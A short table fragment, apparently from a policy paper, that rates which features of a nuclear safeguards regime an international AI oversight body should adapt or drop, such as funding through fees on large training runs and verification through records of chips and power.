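| Confidential handling of company secrets | Adapt | Cleared officials should see the evidence that the public version leaves out |
| Funding mainly from members' dues | Adapt | Fees on large training runs would reduce dependence on Washington and Beijing |
| A fixed significant quantity | Drop | Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed, so experts must be able to revise the threshold quickly |
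| Different duties for nuclear-weapon states | Drop | The leading AI developers are in those states |
| Environmental sampling | Drop | Training leaves no telltale particles; records of chips, power and construction are the nearest substitute |
| Reliance on the Security Council for serious penalties | Drop | The United States and China could veto any penalty against themselves |
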